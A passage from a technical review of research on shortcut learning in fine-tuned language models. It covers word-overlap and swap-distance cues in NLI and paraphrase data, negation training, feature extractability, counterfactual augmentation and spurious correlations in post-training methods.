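Small models still treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard fine-tuning on MNLI got about 10% of HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs right. A procedure that searches for shortcuts and then trains the model to rely on them less raised this to 54%, with large differences between training runs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, prompted without fine-tuning, scored about 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Neither result is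 evidence about the much larger models of late 2026.

### A paraphrase dataset with a hidden cue

A dataset can be designed to defeat one shortcut and still contain another. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, fine-tuned five models on PAWS-QQP, a dataset for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, so counting shared words does not help. Yu and Ettinger expected this to force the models to combine word meanings more carefully. All five models reached accuracies between 80% and 91% on the dataset.

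Yu and Ettinger tested whether the models had become better at composition by comparing their representations of two-word phrases, such as "law school" and "school law", with people's ratings of how similar the phrases are. Because both phrases contain the same words, a model can match the ratings only if it represents how the words combine. The match was poor before fine-tuning and became slightly worse at many layers afterwards. In another test, where every pair of phrases shared exactly one word, the models' representations were barely better than chance at identifying paraphrases.

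Yu and Ettinger found a likely reason in the way the dataset was made. Many of the pairs come from swapping words within a sentence, and a long-distance swap usually changes the meaning while a short one often does not. They defined the relative distance of a swap as

distance = (difference in position of the first swapped word) / (length of the longer sentence)

A simple classifier given only the distance was right 71.3% of the time. The fine-tuned models also tended to answer "not a paraphrase" when the distance was large.

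The cue explains only part of the result, since the best model scored about 20 points higher than the simple classifier. The phrase test is also very different from the task, and a model could get better at comparing whole sentences without changing how it represents two words in isolation. Even so, a model that scored 91% on a dataset meant to require composition showed no sign of better composition elsewhere.

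Training on sentiment labels did slightly better. The sentiment dataset labels the phrases within each sentence as well as the whole sentence, and training on it raised BERT's best correlation with the human ratings from about 0.2 to 0.39. Other models improved less or got worse.

### Constructions in later models

Larger models have shown a similar gap between their performance on what they were trained on and on closely related material. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) studies constructions that have a meaning of their own. In "She hammered the metal flat", the meaning that the hammering made the metal flat comes from the pattern itself. The same pattern has a different meaning in a sentence about an emperor who buried scholars alive, since the burying did not make them alive.

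They generated NLI pairs for eight constructions and fine-tuned two models with about eight billion parameters. They used two hand-written tests from earlier work. One tests the meaning of the eight constructions, and the other includes sentences that have the same form but a different meaning. They gave GPT-4o three examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

| Model | Meaning of the construction: before | after | Same form, different meaning: before | after |
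|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 66% | 33% | 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% | 63% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 91% | 64% | 65% |

People scored 90% and 83% on these tests in the earlier work. Mackintosh and colleagues concluded that the models relied on surface cues and had not learned what the constructions mean.

The gains of 9 and 14 points on the first test are some evidence that the learning carries over, because the training pairs came from a program and the test pairs from people. The lack of progress on the second test is harder to interpret, because the eight constructions did not include the one in the sentence about the emperor. Nothing in the training data showed that the same form can have another meaning, so by Geiger and colleagues' standard, this was not a fair test of what the models could learn from the data. The training pairs were also easy. In a sample of 100,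 nearly all the labels were correct, but many entailed hypotheses almost repeated the premise, and many contradictions differed from it by one word of opposite meaning.

Results are more encouraging for garden-path sentences, whose beginnings mislead the reader. In "The managers heard the secretary resigned", most people first take "the secretary" to be what the managers heard, then slow down at "resigned". Language models usually predict too small a slowdown. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 to match human reading times on one of three types of garden-path sentence. The model's predictions for the other two types also improved, though usually by less than when it was trained on them directly.

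The three types differ in their grammar, so a cue specific to one of them would not have helped with the others. The model could still have learned something simpler than how readers reanalyse a sentence, such as a general tendency to assign lower probability to unexpected verbs.

### Which negation words help with negation in general

Negation is the best-studied case in recent models, and they still make elementary mistakes with it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and to its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether a question expressed the same negation with "not" or with a prefix such as "un-".

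Fine-tuning can make such weaknesses seem to disappear. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that BERT and RoBERTa score above 99% on several parts of two NLI tests of negation after training on those tests' own training sets. Fine-tuned on SNLI instead, both models score 6% on one of the tests. These figures closely resemble LIT's results before and after augmentation.

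Tan and Blanco wanted an improvement that was not tied to one test. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia and trained models to predict, from the first sentence alone, whether the second contained a negation. They compared three kinds of negation: affixes, as in "uncomfortable", single words such as "not", and phrases such as "no longer". Each kind had the same number of training examples, about 558,000. They then tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Before this test, they also trained BERT and RoBERTa, but not the Llama models, on CondaQA's training questions.

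As a control, Tan and Blanco gave the models a similar amount of additional training on sentences without negation, using a more general task about which sentence follows which. Accuracy on CondaQA was as follows:

| Additional training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 54.1% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| General task, no negation | 46.0% | 63.9% | 32.3% | 51.8% |
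| Single words | 48.3% | 65.2% | 48.8% | 59.1% |
| Longer expressions | 48.9% | 65.4% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Affixes | 50.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% | 59.6% |

Training on affixes helped most in all four models, and the benefit extended to other kinds of negation. On questions about passages with single-word negations, RoBERTa scored 70.7% after training on affixes and 67.5% after training on single words. This would not happen if the model had only learned to link particular words to particular answers. Tan and Blanco suggest that affixes helped more because models handle them worse to begin with, and because the training data contained 167 different negative words with affixes but only 36 different single-word negations, with "not" making up 42% of the single-word occurrences.

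RoBERTa had the largest gain from the affixes, 13.9 points, but it also gained 9.8 from the control, a general task unrelated to negation. This weakens the evidence that its improvement came from learning about negation. The other models gained only 0.7 to 3.3 points from the affixes, but their gains are better evidence of learning about negation because they got worse on the general task.

For RoBERTa, the lead of affixes almost disappeared when Tan and Blanco used six words or expressions of each kind equally often: the scores were 66.4% for affixes, 66.1% for single words and 65.8% for longer expressions. In the other three models, the lead over single words grew to between 3 and 4 points, so the greater variety of words with affixes cannot be the whole explanation. On one of the NLI tests, training on affixes lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.7%.

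It is also unclear what the models learned from the task. They never read the sentence with the negation, only the one before it, so they had to learn in what contexts people tend to use negation. The experiments do not show why this should help them answer questions about negated sentences, or why the kind of negation should matter.

Other attempts to improve how models handle negation have weakened their other abilities. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that more training on negation and hedging improved scores on separate negation tests but reduced general ability. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found the same trade-off in document search. Both results fit Liu and colleagues' third outcome, although the gains went beyond the training data. Yoon and colleagues reduced the damage with a training objective that requires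 the answer to change more under negation when the model was more confident in its original answer.

Hedges are words that weaken a claim, such as "may". Training on hedges alone did not improve the negation scores, and the tests did not measure whether it improved how models handle hedges. None of these studies trained a model on one expression of possibility and tested it on another, so they don't show whether examples with "may" would help a model with "perhaps".

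## Which regularity a model learns when several fit the data

A model could fit Min and colleagues' inverted sentences either with a rule about nouns changing position or by analyzing who did what to whom. It could likewise fit LIT's "may" pairs with either the one-word cue or the systematic rule. When several rules fit the training examples, something else must determine which one the model learns.

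### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training labels. For N training pairs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the usual loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The formula contains only the training pairs. If two versions of a model give the same probabilities for those pairs, they have the same loss, however much they disagree about other sentences. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, point out that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many ways of classifying new ones. The data underdetermine the rule, so the result depends on the learner's own preferences among the rules that fit, which researchers call its inductive bias.

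The loss also does little to change a model once one rule works. It pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label, so the push is almost gone by the time p reaches 0.99. A model that learns a cue early can therefore miss most of what the examples could have taught it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 study of image models by Hermann and Lampinen. When two features predicted the labels equally well, the models mostly learned to represent the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. In some cases they relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the labels was simpler.

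### Number sequences with two competing features

This choice is hard to study in ordinary language because every sentence has many features. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, used sequences of ten numbers instead. They trained a small network from scratch to label each sequence 1 or 0. The correct label depended only on a "strong" feature, such as whether the first and last numbers were the same. A "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, was easy to detect and usually occurred together with the strong one.

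They used four strong features and measured how hard each was for the network to detect. Their measure, minimum description length (MDL), is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels when both sides already have the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts each new one:

MDL = Σ −log₂ p(labels in block k | inputs, classifier trained on blocks 1 to k − 1)

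If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts it well, and the labels in later blocks take almost no bits to encode. Guessing takes one bit per label, or 200,000 bits for the 200,000 examples used here. A classifier that is confident and often wrong can take even more.

| Strong feature | Example, shortened to five numbers | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 1 in the sequence | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
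| The first two numbers are the same | 5 5 11 12 2 | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 7 2 11 12 7 | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 11 12 3 3 2 | 250,000 |

Half of the original training sequences had both the weak and the strong feature, and half had neither. A network could therefore label all of them correctly by looking for the weak feature, a 2. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample. Weak-only sequences, labeled 0, have a 2 but not the strong feature, while strong-only sequences, labeled 1, have the strong feature but no 2. The researchers tried every combination of ten amounts of each kind, from none to 100,000. With four strong features and about three runs per combination, this came to 1,191 trained networks.

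### Reading the rule from four accuracies

Jha and colleagues tested every network separately on sequences with only the weak feature, only the strong feature, both and neither. The four accuracies together show which rule a network is probably using. Suppose that the strong feature is having the same number first and last:

| Rule the network follows | Weak only: 7 2 11 12 5 (correct: 0) | Strong only: 7 4 11 12 7 (correct: 1) | Both: 7 2 11 12 7 (correct: 1) | Neither: 7 4 11 12 5 (correct: 0) |
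|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if there is a 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 if there is a 2 and the ends match | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 if the ends match | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A network that only checks for a 2 outputs 1 for the first sequence, where the correct answer is 0, and 0 for the second, where the correct answer is 1. It gets the other two right. An ordinary test set, built like the original training set, contains only sequences of the last two kinds, so this network would score 100% on it, as would a network that had learned the strong feature.

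The same division works for "may", if the strong feature is that the premise presents the main claim as a mere possibility:

- Both: "Alice may be driving a car", followed by "Alice is driving a car". This is the kind of pair that LIT added.
- Weak only: "Alice, who may be ill, is driving", followed by "Alice is driving".
- Strong only: "Perhaps Alice is driving a car", followed by "Alice is driving a car".
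- Neither: an ordinary pair with no expression of possibility.

The parallel is loose because NLI pairs can be neutral for many other reasons, but the third rule in the table has a close equivalent. A model could answer "neutral" only when the word "may" is present and applies to the main claim. This model would handle side remarks correctly but ignore "perhaps".

### What the counterexamples taught

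Jha and colleagues regressed each accuracy on the log of the number of counterexamples, controlling for the size and balance of the training set. Adding weak-only sequences clearly improved accuracy on weak-only sequences (β = 0.37) but had no significant effect on strong-only ones (β = 0.03). The networks had learned not to output 1 just because a sequence contained a 2, but they generally did not start using the strong feature in sequences without a 2.

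The results behind these averages varied with the strong feature. For the three easier features, weak-only counterexamples helped on strong-only sequences, though about three to five times less than on weak-only ones. For the hardest, matching neighbours, they did not help. Even when the training set had equal numbers of weak-only sequences and sequences with both features, the networks stopped relying on the 2 but did not properly learn the strong feature. When the strong feature was the presence of a 1, one weak-only sequence for every 10,000 with both features was enough.

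With up to about 2,000 strong-only counterexamples in the training data, or 1% of the total, accuracy rose on strong-only sequences and on those with both features, but stayed flat or fell on the other two kinds. This would happen if the networks were moving from the first rule in the table towards the second and simply answering 1 more often. Someone who tested them on strong-only sequences alone would see accuracy improve and might conclude that they had learned the strong feature. With more counterexamples, accuracy rose on all four kinds together, which no rule based only on the 2 can explain.

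Weak-only counterexamples produced a similar pattern. They tended to lower accuracy on sequences with both features (β = −0.44), as one would expect if the networks first became less likely to answer 1 whenever a sequence contained a 2. Min and colleagues' inverted sentences, which are weak-only counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, also lowered BERT's accuracy somewhat on genuine entailments. For the hardest strong features, the networks eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy on everything except strong-only sequences, which corresponds to the third rule in the table.

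Strong-only examples are often much harder to produce than weak-only ones. A few templates can generate thousands of sentence pairs that share their words without being entailments, but entailments with no words in common usually have to be written by hand. Jha and colleagues found that with ten or fewer strong-only sequences, no number of weak-only ones improved strong-only accuracy on the hardest feature.

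The experiment was limited to a small network with no pretraining and only one feature of each kind. A pretrained model starts with a great deal of knowledge about language, which could make a strong feature much easier to extract. Jha and colleagues also kept the original training set at 200,000 sequences, so they could not tell whether the turning point depends on the number of counterexamples or on their share of the data.

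### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this idea on pretrained models. They proposed that two quantities predict whether a model will use the target feature t, which determines the label, or the spurious feature s, which only tends to accompany it:

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

evidence against s = (training examples with s but not t) / (all training examples)

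The easier the target feature is to extract compared with the spurious one, the less evidence the model should need.

They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. One pair closely resembles the problem with "may". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" applies to the part of the sentence with "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because "not" is inside a relative clause that doesn't contain "ever". The target feature is a negation in the right position, and the spurious feature is the presence of a negative word anywhere in the sentence.

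Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 examples in which the target feature and the spurious feature always occurred together or not at all, then added examples with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each pair of features, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model's score exceeded 0.99. This rate tended to be lower when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target feature was the easier of the two to extract, the models used it even though nothing in the training data favoured it.

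Lovering and colleagues found that BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when no spurious feature competed with it, so a model's failure to use a feature doesn't show that it can't detect it. They concluded that fine-tuning may not get a model to use a feature that is too hard to extract after pretraining. They stressed that they had found a correlation and had not shown that extractability causes a model to use one feature over another.

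Two details make the result a weaker guide to what a model has learned. Lovering and colleagues found it difficult to write sentences with the target feature alone, so their language tests had none, and a model that required both features would have scored above 0.99, as the third rule did in the number experiment. The measured difficulty of a feature also depends on the method used. In the 2021 version of the number experiment, a match between the first and last numbers had a description length of about 398,000 bits and was harder than a match between neighbours, whereas a year earlier it had been the easier of the two.

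Nobody seems to have made this comparison for "may". RoBERTa's ability to separate permission from possibility suggests that its representations contain some of the relevant information. But the presence of a particular word must be among the easiest things to read from a model's representations. Without much evidence, a model would rely instead on a feature such as "this 'may' applies to the main claim" only if that feature were nearly as easy to read.

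Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found much the same when they rewarded GPT-2 for its output instead of training it on labels. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue a film review in a positive tone if the prompt gave a rating above 6 out of 10, and in a negative tone otherwise. The rating was the target feature, and the spurious feature was the word "review", which usually accompanied high ratings during training. Across several such tasks, GPT-2 needed more counterexamples to stop following the spurious feature when the target feature was harder. They had to make up 1% of the prompts in one task, 5% in another and 50% in a third. Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, so again a model that had unlearned the spurious feature had not necessarily learned the right one.

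### When RoBERTa prefers grammar

Warstadt and colleagues studied how these preferences develop during pretraining. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimated at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks whose training examples fitted two rules equally well, one based on grammar and one on surface features of the sentence.

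In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no sentence labelled 0 had either property. Each test sentence had exactly one of these properties, so a model that followed one rule got every test sentence right and a model that followed the other got every one wrong. The training and test sentences also came from different templates, which made it harder to succeed by recognising a template.

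Most of the models could learn either a surface feature or a grammatical one when the training data were unambiguous, even with little pretraining. But when both features fit the data, the versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base consistently tended to use the grammatical feature, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. A model can therefore represent a grammatical feature with much less pretraining than it needs before it tends to use that feature over a surface one.

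Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. These are the shares at which each version mostly changed over:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%; the change was never complete |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
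| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partly changed over with none |

On one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 disambiguating examples among 10,000 to classify text by whether it had an irregular past tense rather than by whether each word started with a capital letter.

The results on the word "the" are the most encouraging for LIT. Even when its presence predicted the labels perfectly, RoBERTa-base usually ignored it and used grammar instead. If the model treated "may" in the same way, it would not rely on a one-word cue. However, "the" appears in a large share of English sentences and rarely affects what follows from them, which pretraining could have taught the model. "May" does affect what follows from a sentence, so the model is less likely to have learned to ignore it. As Warstadt and colleagues note, NLI depends not only on grammar but also on meaning and world knowledge, and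 a preference for features of that kind probably takes more data to acquire.

### The evidence in LIT's own training data

Some of LIT's training pairs contradicted the plain one-word cue that "may" predicts a neutral label. Of the estimated 2,300 original pairs with "may" in the premise, roughly two thirds, or 1,500, had a label other than neutral. These make up about 0.35% of the training set, a larger share than RoBERTa-base needed in some of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks.

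This makes it less likely that RoBERTa learned the crudest form of the cue, but it doesn't show that the model learned what "may" means. The 1,500 pairs were ordinary MNLI pairs, some with long and complicated premises, while LIT's additions were mostly simple sentences. A model could fit nearly all of these examples by predicting "neutral" when "may" comes right after the subject of a short premise, and otherwise behaving as before. It could also have memorised some of the exceptions. Warstadt and colleagues' disambiguating examples were much cleaner, since they used the same templates as the rest of the training data and reversed only the surface feature.

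### More data, larger models and other training methods

Larger training sets do not remove the ambiguity if they have the same composition. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In a simple model of this process, the difference in reward between the two answers is

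β(θ_c · Δφ_c + θ_s · Δφ_s)

Here Δφ_c is how much the answers differ in the features that make one better, Δφ_s is how much they differ in spurious features such as length, the θs are the weights that the model gives to these features, and β is a constant. Giving weight to a spurious feature helps the model fit the data if better answers tend to have more of that feature, or if it varies along with a feature that matters. Both conditions depend on the distribution of the data, so adding more pairs from the same source does not change them. By the same reasoning, doubling LIT's 13,000 "may" pairs would not have helped determine whether a model learns the cue or the rule.

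Training on "ties" does help. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, with the winner chosen at random. Since neither answer wins consistently, the model does best by giving both the same reward. Moya and colleagues show that the model learns nothing from a tie if it already rewards both answers equally. They could reduce reliance on spurious features with fewer ties by picking those where the model's rewards differed most.

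Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared training methods directly. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted pattern. One method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. The others were direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three models, as the share with the pattern rose from 10% to 90%:

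| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a text: the correct answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

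Shuieh and colleagues concluded that preference methods are more robust in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning is more robust in questions about a text. The table only partly supports this. The methods already differ greatly at 10%, and this difference may come more from how each method affects the models' general ability than from the planted patterns. A model could also adopt a pattern completely without losing accuracy, because an unnecessary word or date doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong.

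The last row is more informative, and it is the closest to LIT because its planted examples all have the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning did worst here, and using a larger model did not help. At 90%, the largest model scored 7.0%, the middle one 13.3% and the smallest 12.2%. DPO's scores fell only a little, perhaps because it also learned from the rejected answers.

Commercial models have similar problems, although their developers train them on far more varied data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such problems in models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. Something about the question evidently set off a habit of contradicting the user.

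Commercial models' training data are secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, whose training data are public. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 training examples corrected false claims about inventions. In one, a user asked when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples or adding questions with true claims reduced this error. All the versions they trained correctly rejected over 90% of the false claims, so a test with only false claims would not have revealed the difference.

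### Longer training and reinterpreted memories

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that supervised fine-tuning can produce generalisation as well as the memorisation it is known for, depending on the conditions. They trained pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B improved greatly at mathematics but little at programming and science, and it became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better at all four than it had been before training, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%.

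Repetition mattered more than problem variety. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Content mattered less than one might expect. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game, full of trial and error and checking, raised the science score to 53.0%, while short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the original problems lowered it to 38.4%. Model size also mattered, since a version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

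Early in training, the models wrote very long answers in which they kept pursuing unproductive ideas. Later, the answers became shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first imitates the length of the solutions and only then, if it is capable enough, learns the methods in them. Jha and colleagues' networks also relied on surface features before they used the strong one.

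Longer training would probably not have the same effect on LIT's pairs. A long solution contains thousands of words to predict, and imitating its length predicts few of them, so the loss stays high enough for the model to keep learning. An NLI pair has only one label to predict, so once the model has learned a cue that gives the right label, the loss hardly changes it further. Ren and colleagues also did not test a cue against a competing rule, so their results show that skills can transfer after supervised fine-tuning, but not which of two competing features a model will learn.

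Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether a model can use facts it has memorised by rote. They invented facts, such as who somebody's mother is, and had models memorise each one as two names with a meaningless symbol between them. They then fine-tuned the models on some of the same facts restated in ordinary language. If a model could then answer questions in ordinary language about the remaining facts, it must have learned what the symbol stood for.

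After Qwen2.5-1.5B had been trained on 100 facts about authors for 20 passes, a second stage of training on one of those facts, with one question, was enough for it to answer 76% of differently worded questions about the facts. More memorisation helped even after the model could recite every fact. When the second stage used 50 facts, accuracy on the new wordings was 89% after six memorisation passes and 98% after ten. The model also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though it had seen the facts only in English.

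The model did less well when it had to infer something from the facts. Even after training on some reversed examples, it answered only 26% of the questions that reversed the mother relation. It scored 36% when it had to combine two facts. With the necessary facts in the prompt, it scored 100% on the first task and 95% on the second, so it could do the reasoning but often failed to apply it to what it had memorised.

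These results suggest that a model can progress beyond memorisation. They are less reassuring about cues, because the memorised facts were all correct and needed only an interpretation. The link between "may" and neutral is wrong for side remarks and permissions, so further training would have to correct it as well as give it a meaning.

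## What the added examples must contain

Further training can correct a link between "may" and the label "neutral" only if some of the examples contradict it. A few such examples are not always enough, because another shortcut could fit them too.

### What one more kind of pair rules out

All 13,000 of LIT's "may" pairs are labeled neutral, so they penalize ignoring "may" and very little else. The table compares them with three other kinds of pair that a developer could add. Each of the last three columns represents a cue that a model might use. A model that uses the cue answers "neutral" when it finds it, and otherwise answers as if "may" were not there.

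| Added pair | Correct label | "May" in the premise | "May" in the premise only | "May" but no "who" in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob may be late" / "Bob is late" (LIT's kind) | neutral | right | right | right |
| "Bob may be in Paris" / "Bob may be in France" | entailment | wrong | right | wrong |
| "Bob, who may be late, has the tickets" / "Bob has the tickets" | entailment | wrong | wrong | right |
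| "Bob, who may be late, has the tickets" / "Bob is late" | neutral | right | right | wrong |

Two of the cues lead to the wrong label for the pair about Paris, but a model that also checks the hypothesis for "may" labels it correctly. Each of the three cues leads to the wrong label for at least one of the two pairs about the tickets. These pairs have the same premise but different labels, so no cue in the premise alone can predict both labels.

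Some cues still predict the labels even in these pairs. A model could answer "neutral" whenever the hypothesis repeats the words after "may be". LIT's edited contradictions count against this cue, because "Alice is playing piano" repeats nothing that follows "may be" in "Alice may be driving a car". Variety still helps, because the remaining cues depend on more of the sentence and should be harder to extract.

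### Counterfactual editing

Counterfactual augmentation trains models on the kind of small, label-changing edits that contrast sets use for testing. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make such edits to SNLI pairs, keeping one sentence fixed and revising the other to fit each of the two labels the pair did not have. One premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. Other workers checked the labels, and the team discarded about 9% of the data.

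Kaushik and colleagues hoped that editing only what matters for the label would separate it from features that merely accompany the label, and that the resulting classifiers would do better on unfamiliar text. Their design makes the hypothesis alone a poor guide to the label, because each original pair has four edited versions, and three of the five pairs share a hypothesis but have different labels. A small network trained on the hypotheses of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, without the premises, scored 60.2% on SNLI. When trained on the hypotheses of the same number of pairs, some original and some edited, it scored 44.0%.

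The edited pairs were also hard for BERT to tell from the originals. It scored 64.8% and 69.7% on the two types of edit, while always giving the more common answer scores 66.7%. LIT's "may" pairs, by contrast, are easy to recognise by that word.

BERT's accuracy on full pairs was as follows:

| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
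| 1,700 ordinary pairs and 6,600 edited ones | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same amount of training data, the edits raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points, but these test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs. Kaushik and colleagues tested transfer to other sources only for a different task, judging whether a review is positive. BERT trained with edited film reviews scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp than BERT trained on the same number of ordinary reviews.

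In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each version on MNLI, another NLI dataset. The model trained on the original and edited pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs.

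On the challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained with 6,600 added edited pairs did worse than both of the other models, including the one trained with no added data.

Lack of variety is part of the explanation. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences and the edited set only 42,500, because an edited sentence mostly repeats its original. Huang and colleagues concluded that if editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data. They still thought the edits were useful for testing.

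### Features that nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to the features workers did not edit. In one example, the premise mentions a lady and her two children eating a pizza. A worker can turn the entailment "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also work. But if the training data contain only edits to the verb, every other word appears equally often with both labels, so "two" looks as irrelevant to the label as "lady".

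They showed this in a simple linear model with a label y of +1 or −1 and three sets of features. The features x₁ and x₂ both matter for the label, and x₃ is spurious. In the original data, each has an average of yμ, with its own μ. An edit reverses the label and moves x₁ to match, but leaves x₂ and x₃ unchanged. Among the examples now labelled +1, half are originals and half are edited examples that used to be labelled −1, so

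average of x₂ when y is +1 = ½(μ₂) + ½(−μ₂) = 0

The same calculation gives zero for x₃, which is the benefit Kaushik and colleagues had hoped for. But the model also loses x₂ and relies on x₁ alone. Suppose that all features have the same variance, that the real features have a total strength of ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = 1, and that the spurious ones are equally strong. On test data where the spurious features no longer go with the label, the model trained with edits has a larger error than a model trained without them if

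‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

In this model, then, edits that cover less than about three quarters of the real signal do more harm than good.

LIT's "may" pairs are incomplete in this way because they add the word without varying its scope. The other features were still informative in the rest of MNLI, which would explain why accuracy on ordinary pairs held up.

Joshi and He then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. These are some of the average accuracies over five runs:

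| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: quantifier changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

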